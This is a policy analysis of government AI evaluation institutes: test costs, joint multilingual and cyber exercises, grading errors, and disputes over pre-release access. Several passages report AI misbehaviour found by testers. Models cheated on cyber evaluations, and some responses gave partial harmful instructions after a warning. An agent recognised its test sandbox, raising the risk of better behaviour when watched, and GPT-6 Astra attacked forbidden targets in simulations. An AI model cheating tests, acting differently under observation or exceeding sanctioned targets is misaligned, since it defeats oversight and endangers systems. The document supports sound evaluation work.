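Here *F* is the cost of building the test, *n* is the number of models for which it gives useful results, and *r* is the cost of running it on one model. If five engineers, each costing 10,000 dollars a month, had spent the five months on Zero Energy, building it would have cost 250,000 dollars. Each result would then cost about 85,000 dollars if the test were useful for three models, and about 10,000 dollars if it were useful for 30. AISI studied more than 30 frontier systems in two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, so a test that stayed hard for that long could be useful for many models.

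Few tests are likely to last that long. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, the length roughly doubles during the five months it takes to build a test. For a test to still be hard a year after it opens, its tasks must be about 12 times as long as those models can reliably complete when its designers begin work. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat the trend, so even 12 times may not be enough.

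Zero Energy was also easier than AISI intended. An error in the router's settings let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer computers. The simulated company had no security team to respond to an attack, and AISI had switched off one of Windows' protections because it did not work well in the simulation. AISI calls the result a lower bound on what the models can do. This is reasonable in that larger budgets or better tools might help the models get further, but the router error made the test easier, so the result could also overstate their ability. In the next version, AISI will isolate the network better and test models from both outside and inside it, according to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

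A test that the best models have solved can still be useful for testing weaker ones. AISI found in July 2026 that leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The NCSC expects open models to match Astra's hacking skills during 2027. Zero Energy could help governments detect when that happens, as long as its details stay out of the models' training data.

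### Budgets and staff

Governments report their testing budgets in different ways, so comparisons are rough. The UK institute had a budget of about 66 million pounds a year in 2025. The US Congress provided up to 10 million dollars for the US institute in 2024, and Canada announced 50 million Canadian dollars over five years. The UK institute's budget was several times larger than either of the others, though the US figure is old and covers only the institute's start.

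Staff numbers are just as hard to compare. AISI had more than 30 technical researchers in May 2024 and has grown considerably since. The EU's AI Office had over 125 staff in 2025, but many of them write or enforce rules instead of testing models. Author credits from the network's July 2025 exercise give a better idea of who can spare people for joint work. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) counts about 14 from Australia, 12 from Singapore, 11 from the UK, 9 from Canada, 7 from South Korea, 6 from France, 4 each from Kenya and the AI Office, and 3 from Japan.

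Australia drew on experts from five outside organisations, including its national science agency and two security companies, according to its Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). Its high number therefore does not mean that it had the largest institute. A small institute can do more than its own staff could alone if its country has other experts who are available when needed.

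Much of this work is reading records of what models did. AISI has found cheating in all its evaluations of cyber capability, so a score alone does not show that a model solved a task as intended. The July 2025 exercise gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages, which produced about 2,800 records for people to judge. At ten minutes per record, judging them all would take about 470 hours.

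### The testing network

The network began in San Francisco in November 2024 with the ten members it still has: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* (Jackson, 2024) reports that governments and other funders allocated more than $11 million to research on AI-generated content at the launch. The US was the network's first chair. The members do all the testing, and the network cannot require one member to accept another's results.

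Just before the network's launch, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) advised the members to choose urgent work that they could do better together, and particularly recommended agreeing on what companies' safety frameworks should contain. The members have concentrated on the narrower subject of testing methods.

The network's change of name in December 2025 made this official, and the UK became its coordinator. The new name replaces "safety" with "measurement, evaluation and science", which suits governments that disagree about how far to regulate AI but all want reliable measurements. The work now also has a commercial purpose. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) presents shared methods as a way to build trust in AI and encourage people to adopt it.

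A coordinator can arrange meetings and see that work gets finished, but two institutes that trust each other can share more sensitive work than all ten in the network could. The UK also has agreements with individual countries. AISI agreed with its US counterpart in April 2024 to test models jointly and exchange staff. It signed an agreement with Australia's institute in May 2026, and the next month the UK issued a joint statement with Germany, which is not a member of the network.

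### Three joint exercises

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | School arithmetic, reading comprehension and knowledge in 14 languages | Safeguards in ten languages; hacking tasks | AI agents: fraud and leaks of private information in nine languages; hacking tasks |
| Models tested | Llama-3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | Two agents for fraud and leaks, two open models for hacking, all anonymised |
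| Leads | US, UK and Singapore | Singapore, Japan and the UK | Singapore and the UK |
| Others recorded as running models | None | Australia | Australia, France, South Korea and the EU's AI Office |

The members designed these exercises to improve their methods, not to decide whether a model was safe to release. Nothing in the published reports suggests that they tested an unreleased model together. The network ran three exercises in nine months, but Adan and colleagues found no later joint exercise published by October 2026, so it apparently ran none for more than a year.

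### The mistake that three separate runs exposed

In the November 2024 pilot, the US, British and Singaporean institutes gave the same model the same set of school arithmetic problems. The model scored 89.9 percent in Singapore's test and 96.4 percent in the US institute's. The three teams exchanged code and read the model's answers together. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* traces the gap to differences in how the testing software picked out the final answer and how long it let the model reason.

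The correction cut the share of answers marked wrong in Singapore's run from 10.1 to 3.8 percent, raising the model's score to 96.2 percent. More than 60 percent of the model's apparent errors had therefore come from the test itself. An institute working alone might have published the lower score without suspecting a problem. The error was harmless in school arithmetic, but a similar error in a weapons test could make a dangerous model look safe.

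On the reading test, the US institute scored the model at 82.7, Singapore at 77.5 and the UK at 73.3. The US team had spent more time improving its instructions and asked the model to reason step by step, while the other two used basic instructions. All three scores could be correct, because they measured what the model did with different amounts of help. When testing for a dangerous ability, the highest score is usually the most relevant, since a determined attacker would also improve the instructions.

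The later exercises made this kind of discovery less likely. In February 2025 Singapore ran the language tests for everyone on its own software, Moonshot. Australia and Japan then repeated the tests in Mandarin and Japanese to see whether a different computing environment changed the results. For the hacking tasks, the members agreed on software and instructions in advance, which saved time compared with November, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). But sharing software removed part of the check that had made the first exercise valuable. If all three institutes had used Singapore's original code in the pilot, they would probably all have got 89.9 and had no reason to look for a mistake.

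### What native speakers noticed

The strongest case for an international network is that no single institute has expert speakers of every language. In the February 2025 exercise, members translated more than 6,000 prompts into nine languages. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and "jailbreaks", which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) found that responses in other languages were somewhat less safe than those in English, though generally within about 10 to 15 percent. Protection against jailbreaks was weakest.

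Singapore used another AI model to grade the responses, and people in each country then checked the grades. The automatic grades looked fairly similar across languages, but the human reviewers disagreed with them more than 5 percent of the time in six of the ten languages, most often in Japanese (18.9 percent) and Telugu (15.0 percent). The reviewers also noticed responses in Cantonese, Kiswahili and several other languages that began with a warning and then gave partial instructions for something harmful. An institute that looked only at the automatic grades could have missed these responses.

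AI agents were even harder to grade. In July 2025 the members gave two agents simulated tools, such as email and banking, and asked them to do tasks that were harmful or contained a hidden trap. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the larger agent behaved safely in about 46 percent of tasks on average and the smaller one in about 23 percent. The two automatic judges disagreed with people in 15 to 41 percent of cases, depending on the language, and were usually too lenient. For example, at least one judge passed an agent that had begun a malicious task and then stopped to ask a question.

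These errors can change a conclusion. If a judge disagreed with people 23 percent of the time and always erred towards leniency, an agent that was safe in 46 percent of tasks would appear safe in 69 percent.

The differences between languages are less certain because each result comes from a single run, and a gap of 2 percentage points amounts to about three tasks. Some of the agents' failures also came from mistakes in translated software rather than unsafe behaviour. The disagreement between judges and people is better established because it appeared in both exercises and in many languages.

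Local knowledge also improved the tasks. Kenya wrote ten tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and France contributed some from an existing research benchmark. But the judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India, where most Telugu and Hindi speakers live, does not belong to the network.

### Which settings mattered

For the hacking tasks of July 2025, the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open models on two public sets of puzzles, Cybench and Intercode, and changed one setting at a time. The choice of puzzle set made the most difference by far. Removing a tool or rewording the instructions had no significant effect. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes output more random, reduced one model's success but not the other's. Ten attempts at each puzzle gave barely more certainty than five.

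AISI's summary of the results, *International joint testing exercise*, attributes the sensitivity to temperature to Model F, while the full report attributes it to Model E. The mix-up has no practical consequences because both models are anonymous.

Reading the records of failed attempts revealed a more serious problem. In 13 to 40 percent of the tasks they failed, the models had run into faults in the simulated computers, such as missing files. The tasks could still be solved in other ways, but the faults may have made the models look less capable than they were.

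A single careful institute could have discovered most of this alone. Dividing the work mainly saved time and gave people at several institutes practice with the same software. The findings may also go out of date as quickly as the tests. In July 2025, doubling the limit from 2.5 million tokens per attempt to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. In 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos Preview 100 million tokens on its simulated networks, and the model was still improving when it reached the limit. AISI had warned that more capable models might need higher limits. An institute that copied the 2025 setting would have seriously underestimated the newer model.

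### Taking part without being able to repeat the test

The members contribute very different things. The UK and Singapore ran models in all three exercises, Australia in two, and the US, Japan, France, South Korea and the AI Office in one each. Adan and colleagues found no record that Canada or Kenya ran a model in any. Kenya translated material, judged responses and wrote new tasks, but Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform and scored them by its own rules.

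Adan and colleagues argue that members in this position have taken part in an evaluation without gaining the ability to conduct one. They recommend that every participant have direct access to the models and compute, lead at least one part of the exercise, and have the right to publish separately. Funding alone would not be enough if the lead institute still decided what to test and how.

The best reply is the earlier best-shot argument for specialisation. Kenya's knowledge of local fraud is more useful to the group than a second copy of Singapore's platform. Poverty cannot be the whole explanation, because Canada is rich and had a similar role. Canada may have chosen to specialise. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that public documents cannot settle this and may omit work by the smaller participants.

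Specialisation becomes risky when an institute has to test something alone. If a new model gave harmful answers in Kiswahili, Kenya would have the experts to recognise the problem but might depend on Singapore to run the test. The US did not take part in the July 2025 exercise, so a country also cannot assume that the same partners will always take part. Letting every member rerun the tests it helped to write would be a modest remedy. For open models, this would take little more than shared software and some rented computing power.

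### Guidance and the questions left open

In July 2026 the network completed its first best-practice document and met in Seoul to discuss it. The document is for outside evaluators as well as government institutes, and builds on NIST AI 800-2, guidance from the US standards agency that houses CAISI. It covers how to define an evaluation's purpose, choose suitable tests, make results comparable, get the best performance out of a model, keep records, and find faults.

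This guidance addresses many of the problems from the joint exercises. Evaluators who follow it should record the kinds of settings that caused Singapore's low score and report how hard they tried to improve the model's answers. But the guidance is voluntary, and it doesn't include a score at which a government should worry.

Three members also wrote about questions on which the network has no common answer:

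- **Models or whole systems?** Singapore's institute discusses how to test a complete product, with its tools, data and safeguards. The result is closer to what users will encounter, but it may not apply to another product that uses the same model.
- **How much should evaluators publish?** Canada's institute argues for as much openness as possible about aims and methods, while keeping back details about weapons, hacking or ways around safeguards. This protects the tests, but also makes them harder for outsiders to check.
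- **What comes first when resources are short?** France's institute recommends asking which decision the evaluation will inform and what result would change it. It would begin with a quick test and go deeper only if that found something.

The French advice would save the most work if governments agreed on which decisions they faced. A regulator that can order changes to a model needs different evidence from an institute that only advises ministers. After Seoul, the members planned to work on guidance for agents, where their automatic judges had performed badly.

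### Shared tools

Software is the easiest part of evaluation to share. In April 2024 AISI published Inspect, a free toolkit that lets evaluators set up tasks, connect a model to tools, score its answers and record each step. That November it added dozens of ready-made evaluations. It has since released software for running agents in sandboxes, reading long records of their behaviour, and stopping a test once the result is precise enough. In June 2026 it published parts of its other research software as an "engineering playbook".

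An institute that starts with these tools can spend its first months on dangers that matter to its own country instead of rebuilding basic software. Sharing can continue even when a government does not take part in a joint exercise. The US was absent from the July 2025 exercise, but the other participants ran Cybench with code that CAISI had published.

Institutes that share tools also share the tools' weaknesses. A scoring error in Inspect could affect every institute that uses it, although its open code lets more people look for errors. Models might also recognise a shared test environment. In April 2026 AISI reported that an agent inside one of its sandboxes had identified the institute by name, worked out who was operating it and reconstructed some of its recent research. If many governments used identical sandboxes, a model that learned to recognise one could recognise them all and perhaps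 behave better during tests. Institutes could reduce this risk by sharing the underlying software but varying the simulated companies, files and users.

Test content is harder to share because it might leak. A simulated network such as Zero Energy could in theory go to a few trusted institutes under a confidentiality agreement, which would spread the cost of building it over more users.

### Which repetition is wasteful?

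Zero Energy's costs suggest that one institute should build a test and the others should reuse it, because building it costs far more than running it. Under the earlier assumptions, five institutes that each built and ran their own version would spend about 1.26 million dollars in total. If one built it and all five ran it, they would spend 260,000 dollars. Even if each institute spent another 20,000 dollars checking the simulation, the group would still save about 70 percent.

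Governments that share a network should still check it. SpecterOps and the NCSC had both worked on Zero Energy with AISI, and the router was still set up wrongly. If five governments had relied on the same network without examining it, all five would have missed the fault. A second test adds most when it can fail for different reasons than the first, as the earlier arithmetic of redundant tests showed.

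By this standard, much of the known repetition is useful. Australia's and Japan's reruns in 2025 checked Singapore's results with little extra effort. When AISI and CAISI jointly assessed the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 in July 2026, they could compare findings before telling their two governments that it trailed the leading American models on hacking. The British and American institutes also tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 together in late 2024. A joint test spares a lab from answering the same questions twice, though who gets to see a new model, and when, has since become disputed.

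Overlap within one government is harder to defend. According to a June 2026 report, a US executive order gave a new group work that CAISI already did. Two American bodies with the same task would compete for the same few specialists and could ask a lab for the same access twice. The new group might still be worth having if it brought classified knowledge or methods that CAISI lacked. Otherwise, its funding would probably do more good at CAISI.

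The amount of waste is unknown. There seems to be no public list of which institute has built which tests, and the most sensitive tests are secret. The members could share such a list with one another without revealing any test questions. An entry such as "simulated hospital network, completed in March, unsolved" would be enough to stop another institute from building the same test.

### Could countries accept one another's tests?

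Mutual recognition would go further than sharing tools. The OECD's system for chemical safety data is probably the most successful example. Since 1981, companies have been able to test a new pesticide once to sell it in several member countries. The other countries must accept the data if the laboratory followed the OECD's test guidelines and its Principles of Good Laboratory Practice, which set rules for staff, equipment and records. Each government inspects its own laboratories, and experts from other countries review the inspections. Some non-members, including Brazil, India and South Africa, also take part.

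The countries accept the data but may reach different conclusions from it, so one may approve a pesticide that another bans. In 2019 the OECD estimated that its chemicals programme saved governments and industry a net 309 million euros a year, mainly by avoiding repeated tests. The estimate depends on an assumption about how many tests companies would otherwise have repeated, which nobody can observe directly.

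The Common Criteria are a standard for testing the security of products such as smart cards and firewalls. A vendor pays a licensed laboratory to test a product, a national authority certifies it, and about 30 countries recognise the certificate. A vendor that would otherwise need five national tests pays for one. No reliable estimate of the total savings seems to exist. In 2006 the US Government Accountability Office criticised the American scheme for lacking performance measures.

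Countries also limit how far they trust one another's certificates under the Common Criteria. The standard has seven levels of assurance, and countries used to recognise certificates up to the fourth. Since 2014 they have generally done so only up to the second, unless the product meets a detailed set of requirements that several countries wrote together. For the most sensitive products, governments still want their own tests.

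| | Chemical safety data | Common Criteria | AI testing in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What laboratories test | A substance that is the same everywhere | A particular version of a product | A model whose version, safeguards and settings may differ |
| Methods | Public and stable | Public, with requirements for each type of product | Voluntary guidance; many dangerous-capability tests are secret |
| Check on the testers | Government inspections, reviewed by other countries | Licensed laboratories and national authorities | No common inspection or licence |
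| What other countries accept | The data | The certificate, mostly at lower levels | Nothing automatically |
| Estimated savings | €309 million a year for the whole chemicals programme | No overall estimate | None |

Either system would be difficult to copy for AI testing. A chemical guideline can stay in use for decades, whereas one generation of models failed Zero Energy and the next passed it. Chemical laboratories work from published methods, so a foreign inspector can check each step. An AI institute would have to show inspectors questions that it keeps secret from almost everyone else. The chemicals system also saves money because governments require tests before a sale, and recognizing foreign results spares companies from repeating them. Where AI testing is voluntary, labs have no legal duty to repeat tests, so recognition would not save them that expense.

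The savings would also be different. A long animal study is expensive each time it is done, so accepting someone else's data saves a lot of money. A run of Zero Energy costs a few hundred dollars, so accepting another country's AI result would mainly save time for the people who set up the test and read the records, and for the AI lab that arranges access. Governments might save more by sharing the test itself, and each could still get its own result.

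The principle of accepting data without accepting conclusions carries over well to model testing. A testing institute could give its partners the exact version of the model, the settings, the full record of each run and the reasons for each grade. Each government could then judge the danger for itself. The July 2026 guidance already covers much of this record-keeping. AEF-1, a standard that a group of independent evaluators published in December 2025, adds minimum conditions for outside testers, including enough access, time and freedom to analyse the results. No one has the authority to inspect an institute and confirm that it followed the rules.

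Governments could begin by recognizing each other's tests in particular languages. If Japan's institute has checked a model's safeguards in Japanese, another country has little reason to repeat the work and may have nobody who could do it well. Tests of whether a model helps with biological weapons or major cyberattacks would probably come last, because a missed danger could do so much harm and because governments are least willing to rely on foreigners where their own security is at stake, as with the upper levels of the Common Criteria.

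## Who gets to test a new model, and in what order?

Until a lab releases a model, outsiders can test it only with the lab's consent. In 2026 the US government began to influence which outsiders American labs gave access to, and when. Britain had the most to lose, because it has a well-funded testing institute but must ask American companies for access to most of the models it wants to test.

### What a tester gets before release

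The lab picks a nearly finished version of the model and gives the tester a private connection to it. The lab may keep training the model or adding safeguards during testing, so the released model may differ from the one tested. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini*, OpenAI said AISI had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra and that the released model had stricter protections against high-risk hacking requests.

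Testers seldom get much time with a new model. METR had about four weeks with OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in August 2025, and the US review procedure of 2026 allows up to 30 days. That is enough for the runs themselves if a tester can use many copies of the model at once. GPT-6 Astra's 12 attempts at Zero Energy, at the median time of 42.6 hours each, would take three weeks in sequence but about two days in parallel. Preparing the tests, reading the records and repeating doubtful runs take longer.

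Labs protect a model by training it to refuse dangerous requests and by adding classifiers, which are separate programs that scan requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. Testers need the classifiers off to measure what the model can do, because a blocked answer hides an ability, but they need them on to measure how well the lab has protected the public. The AI Security Institute (AISI) switched off the safeguards against hacking for Zero Energy, and its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results do not describe the public version.

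Access also differs in depth. The shallowest kind gives testers only the model's answers. Testers who also see the model's written reasoning are more likely to notice when the model cheated or suspected it was being tested. Testers who know how the safeguards work can look for weak points directly instead of guessing. *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), a summary of OpenAI's own account, describes special test configurations that the company made for AISI, and tools and design details that it had not published.

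The lab needs the results early because only the lab can fix the model. Government testers also brief their ministers, and the British prime minister saw the Zero Energy findings before AISI published them. What the public learns depends on the terms between the tester and the lab. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5 before METR could publish it. AISI published its report on GPT-6.2 Astra two weeks after the model's release, too late to help anyone deciding whether to use the model on release day.

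### Voluntary agreements and legal powers

The US and British institutes both rely on voluntary agreements with labs, and a lab that refuses a request from either one breaks no law. But the US government has other powers over American companies, including export controls, so they have more reason to cooperate with the US institute.

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission the right to evaluate general-purpose models, which it has been able to enforce since August 2026. It can do so when a developer's documents leave doubt about whether the developer is obeying the law, or to investigate a serious EU-wide risk. The Commission can demand access through an API or other technical means, including access to source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever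 is higher.

These powers are much stronger than Britain's, but they don't make the Commission an early tester. The Act covers models that companies put on the EU market, and the Commission must give reasons when it asks for access. These rules suit an investigation of a model already on sale better than a routine check in the month before release.

In November 2026 Australia's government announced that it too would legally require frontier AI companies operating in the country to allow independent evaluation. A new regulator would enforce the rule, and the Australian AI Safety Institute would supply the expertise. The law firm Piper Alderman notes in *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) that the government has published no draft law, starting date or threshold for which models the rule would cover.

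| | US agreements | UK agreements | EU AI Act | Australian plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | Voluntary | Voluntary | Law | Law, not yet drafted |
| When testing happens | Before and after release | Before release | Mainly once a model is on the market | Undecided |
| If a lab refuses | No penalty in the agreements, but the government has other powers over the lab | No penalty | A fine | "Significant penalties" |
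| Power over release | Export controls | None | Can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model | Undecided |

More countries have signed a weaker commitment, the "Paris call for AI safety and security". Canada, Bahrain, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed it with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Cohere. The companies agreed to permit some independent testing, but a company could meet that commitment by admitting one private evaluator and no foreign government. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed and that it was unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

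### From new agreements to a dispute, May to December 2026

In May the US Commerce Department announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let CAISI evaluate their models before and after release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that the department had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, so CAISI then had formal arrangements with five of the largest American developers.

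On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary review of new frontier models. The same month, the government put Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 under export controls, which effectively took them off the market. Anthropic restored access after weeks of negotiation and security work.

Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* reports, citing one unnamed source, that officials then asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to a small set of approved partners at first. The claim has some support, since OpenAI said publicly in June that it would limit new models to trusted partners in response to government requests. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly told staff that this was not the company's preferred long-term arrangement. GPT-5.6 came out on 9 July.

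The evidence is thinner for CNBC's report later in July that the government now had to approve the lists of organisations that get early use of Anthropic's and OpenAI's most capable hacking models. CNBC cited two unnamed people, who said the approvals would go through Gold Eagle, a new federal clearing house for software vulnerabilities. A White House official replied that the government does not approve releases and that companies take part voluntarily, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. A company that has just seen a competitor lose two products for weeks may not feel free to refuse, even if participation is formally voluntary, but that does not confirm that officials were approving each list.

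*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, according to a White House official, the review procedure was ready by the August deadline. The procedure tests whether a model can carry out cyberattacks. The June order lets the government see a model up to 30 days before release and expressly rules out a compulsory licence. On 4 August, officials discussed the framework in Washington with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that officials do not plan to publish it.

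Hiding the test questions makes sense because a developer could train a model to pass them and an attacker could learn from them. It is harder to justify hiding which models qualify, how long a review takes and who sees the results. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that the most important technology in the world should not have "secret, voluntary rules". Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports that companies officials have not briefed may stay out because they don't know what they would be joining. Secrecy also keeps foreign testing institutes from judging which of their own tests a US review has made unnecessary.

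The dispute with Britain became public in September. AISI said in a letter that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to the Mythos 5.1 model. The letter confirms that AISI lacked access to one important model, but not that Washington was the cause.

On 24 September Politico reported, from unnamed sources, that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until US agencies had examined them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, links the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched two days earlier. An unnamed senior US official defended the practice, telling Politico that "they're American companies and this has been our policy" with every new frontier model. Neither company had replied to Kelly's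 request for confirmation when he published.

If the account is right, Washington asked for a delay, not a permanent ban. A delay can still deprive a tester of most of the benefits of pre-deployment access. Once a lab launches a model, AISI can use it like any other customer, but the safeguards are on and it is too late to get faults fixed before release.

AISI still had early access to at least one model. On 28 September it published results for GPT-6 Astra, which it had tested with the classifiers off before the model's release early that month. This fits the US official's description, because American agencies could have examined the model first and still left AISI some time to test it.

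On 12 October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express. He did not name all the models, and ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely. He also said that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". His statement is good evidence that AISI could test Google's newest model, but weaker evidence about the two companies in the dispute.

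AISI's publication on 1 December gives a clearer answer for OpenAI, because the company confirmed that AISI had used a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. It does not establish whether US agencies tested the model first. Anthropic's position is less clear. AISI named only OpenAI models in its Zero Energy results, and the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) says only that the institute expects to test other labs' models in the future.

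### Should one government go first?

The US has reasonable grounds for wanting to test a new model first. A frontier model without its safeguards can be a powerful hacking tool, so each organisation with access is another place where a spy might steal a password or test records. Some US tests may depend on classified knowledge, for example about nuclear weapons, that American agencies won't share even with close allies. If those agencies test first and find a serious flaw, the lab can fix it before anyone else uses the model. The US government can also do more with the results because, unlike Britain, it has legal power over the lab.

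These arguments mostly support controlling how foreign testers get access, not making them wait. The model stays on the lab's machines whichever government is testing it. British staff or computers that pose a security risk on the first day will pose about the same risk a month later, unless the lab fixes something important in between. AISI is also a state body that works with the National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The US official's stated reason, that the companies are American, explains why Washington can ask for priority but not why an ally should have to wait.

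Waiting puts other countries at risk. A lab may release a model in many countries on the same day, and a criminal can use it against a British hospital from anywhere, even from a country where the lab doesn't sell it. Early testing also helps a government defend its own networks. After the Zero Energy results, the National Cyber Security Centre warned that risk assessments from 2025 or earlier were probably out of date and told organisations to disconnect systems that don't need the internet. A week earlier, a major AI-assisted attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions had cut millions of benefit claimants off from online services for days. The government had not said who was behind the attack, and nothing links it to an untested model, but it suggests how useful a few weeks' warning could be.

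The government that tests a model first also has a conflict of interest. If the test reveals that the model can break software used all over the world, that government can warn everyone or keep the method for its own spies. Even an ally that doesn't believe the US would keep the method secret could prefer to have its own testers present.

The order of testing matters less if the tests overlap. Suppose a lab offers a model 30 days before release, US agencies need 20 days and Britain's AISI needs 15. If AISI has to wait until the US agencies finish, it would end on day 35. Either the release would slip by five days or AISI would lose a third of its testing time, and in both cases no days would be left for repairs. If AISI starts a week after the US agencies, it finishes on day 22, leaving eight days for repairs. The US agencies still get a week alone with the model, which should be enough to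 find an obvious danger. A short head start therefore gives them much of the security benefit while making AISI wait 7 days instead of 20.

The American and British AI safety institutes could also test together, as they did with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. If British staff worked at a secure American site, the lab would have to approve and monitor only that site, and each team could still use its own tests. But the United States would lose the advantage of seeing the results first, and British testers might not be able to bring their most secret methods.

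Laws that require access don't remove the conflict. If Australia demanded an evaluation that Washington had told a lab not to allow, the lab would have to disobey one of them or keep its model out of Australia. Staying out would protect the lab from the Australian regulator, but people elsewhere could still use the model to attack Australian computers.

American priority in testing can also disadvantage the United States. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, warned in July that the country could lose the AI race if it slowed itself down with rules that others ignore. He was reacting to Kimi K3, a Chinese model that matched or beat leading American ones on at least one independent benchmark. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, all governments can test it at the same time, but none can stop the release or have flaws fixed in copies that people have already downloaded.

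### What shared results can and cannot replace

If the US tested first, sharing the results with its allies would undo part of the damage. Britain would learn about dangers that American testers had found and could warn hospitals and banks. It could also skip tests that the Americans had done well and spend its limited time on others. Smaller countries with no access would gain the most.

A British government that relied on the results of an American test would miss whatever that test missed, including problems that a second, different test might have caught. A summary also gives the reader little chance to catch a mistake like the one behind Singapore's low arithmetic score, which three teams found only by comparing code and records.

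British tests can also find behavior that a US review of hacking ability might not cover. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, the AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether the model would attack forbidden targets when told only to complete a hacking exercise. AISI used another AI model to simulate every computer involved, so no action could reach a real system. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra attacked forbidden targets more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did. Because the US framework is unpublished, outsiders can't tell whether its tests would have covered this behavior.

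Results can also come too late, or with the important parts removed for secrecy. Sharing would work better if the United States promised allies a date before release and supplied the full record of each run, including the model version, settings and active safeguards. Even then, Britain could not ask the model new questions. Someone would still need access to investigate an odd result, or to tell a minister whether a British electricity company's defences would hold.

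### Evaluators inside the labs

Testing just before release misses the period when a lab uses the model internally. Staff may give a new model access to code and computers long before customers see it, and a government tester who arrives a month before launch sees little of this use. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed giving outside evaluators permanent access to labs so that they could check safety measures continuously. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) describes this as part of a plan that also includes common safety standards among labs and coordination between governments. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed to admitting such evaluators without waiting for others, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

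US federal bank examiners work inside the largest banks all year and report to agencies that can order a bank to change its practices. An evaluator embedded in an AI lab would have similar access but might not be backed by an agency with that power. A lot therefore depends on who chooses and pays the evaluators, whether the lab can dismiss them, and whether they may publish a serious finding without the lab's consent. Long contact with lab staff could make evaluators better informed but also more reluctant to embarrass people they see every day.

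Embedded evaluators would help foreign governments only if they could share their findings with them. A private evaluator at Anthropic could in principle have told AISI how Mythos 5.1 performed while AISI had no access to the model. But the US could ask the lab to forbid that too, and the evaluator would probably be an American organisation.

Private companies already test particular skills for labs. Irregular, a security company, worked with OpenAI to examine GPT-6 Astra. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real systems (38 percent), while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15 percent). AISI's simulated network also showed a large improvement between the two models, and the agreement is reassuring because the methods were so different. GPT-5.6 Sol solved some of Irregular's challenges even though it failed every attempt at Zero Energy, a result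 that on its own might suggest the model had no serious hacking ability.

### Tests among competitors and a common standards body

Elon Musk of xAI proposed that competing labs test one another's models before release. Anthropic and OpenAI had done something similar in 2025, each running its own safety tests on models the other had already released, with some outside safeguards relaxed. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70 percent of questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes. Each company therefore learned about a trade-off it might have overlooked in its own products.

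A competitor has the skills to test a frontier model and a strong motive to find its faults. It also has a motive to exaggerate them, delay a launch or copy what it sees. Two labs that test each other regularly might instead become too lenient. These problems are smaller for a model already on sale, as in the 2025 tests, than for one whose abilities and launch date are still secret. A neutral organisation could reduce them by running each lab's tests without letting the labs see one another's models.

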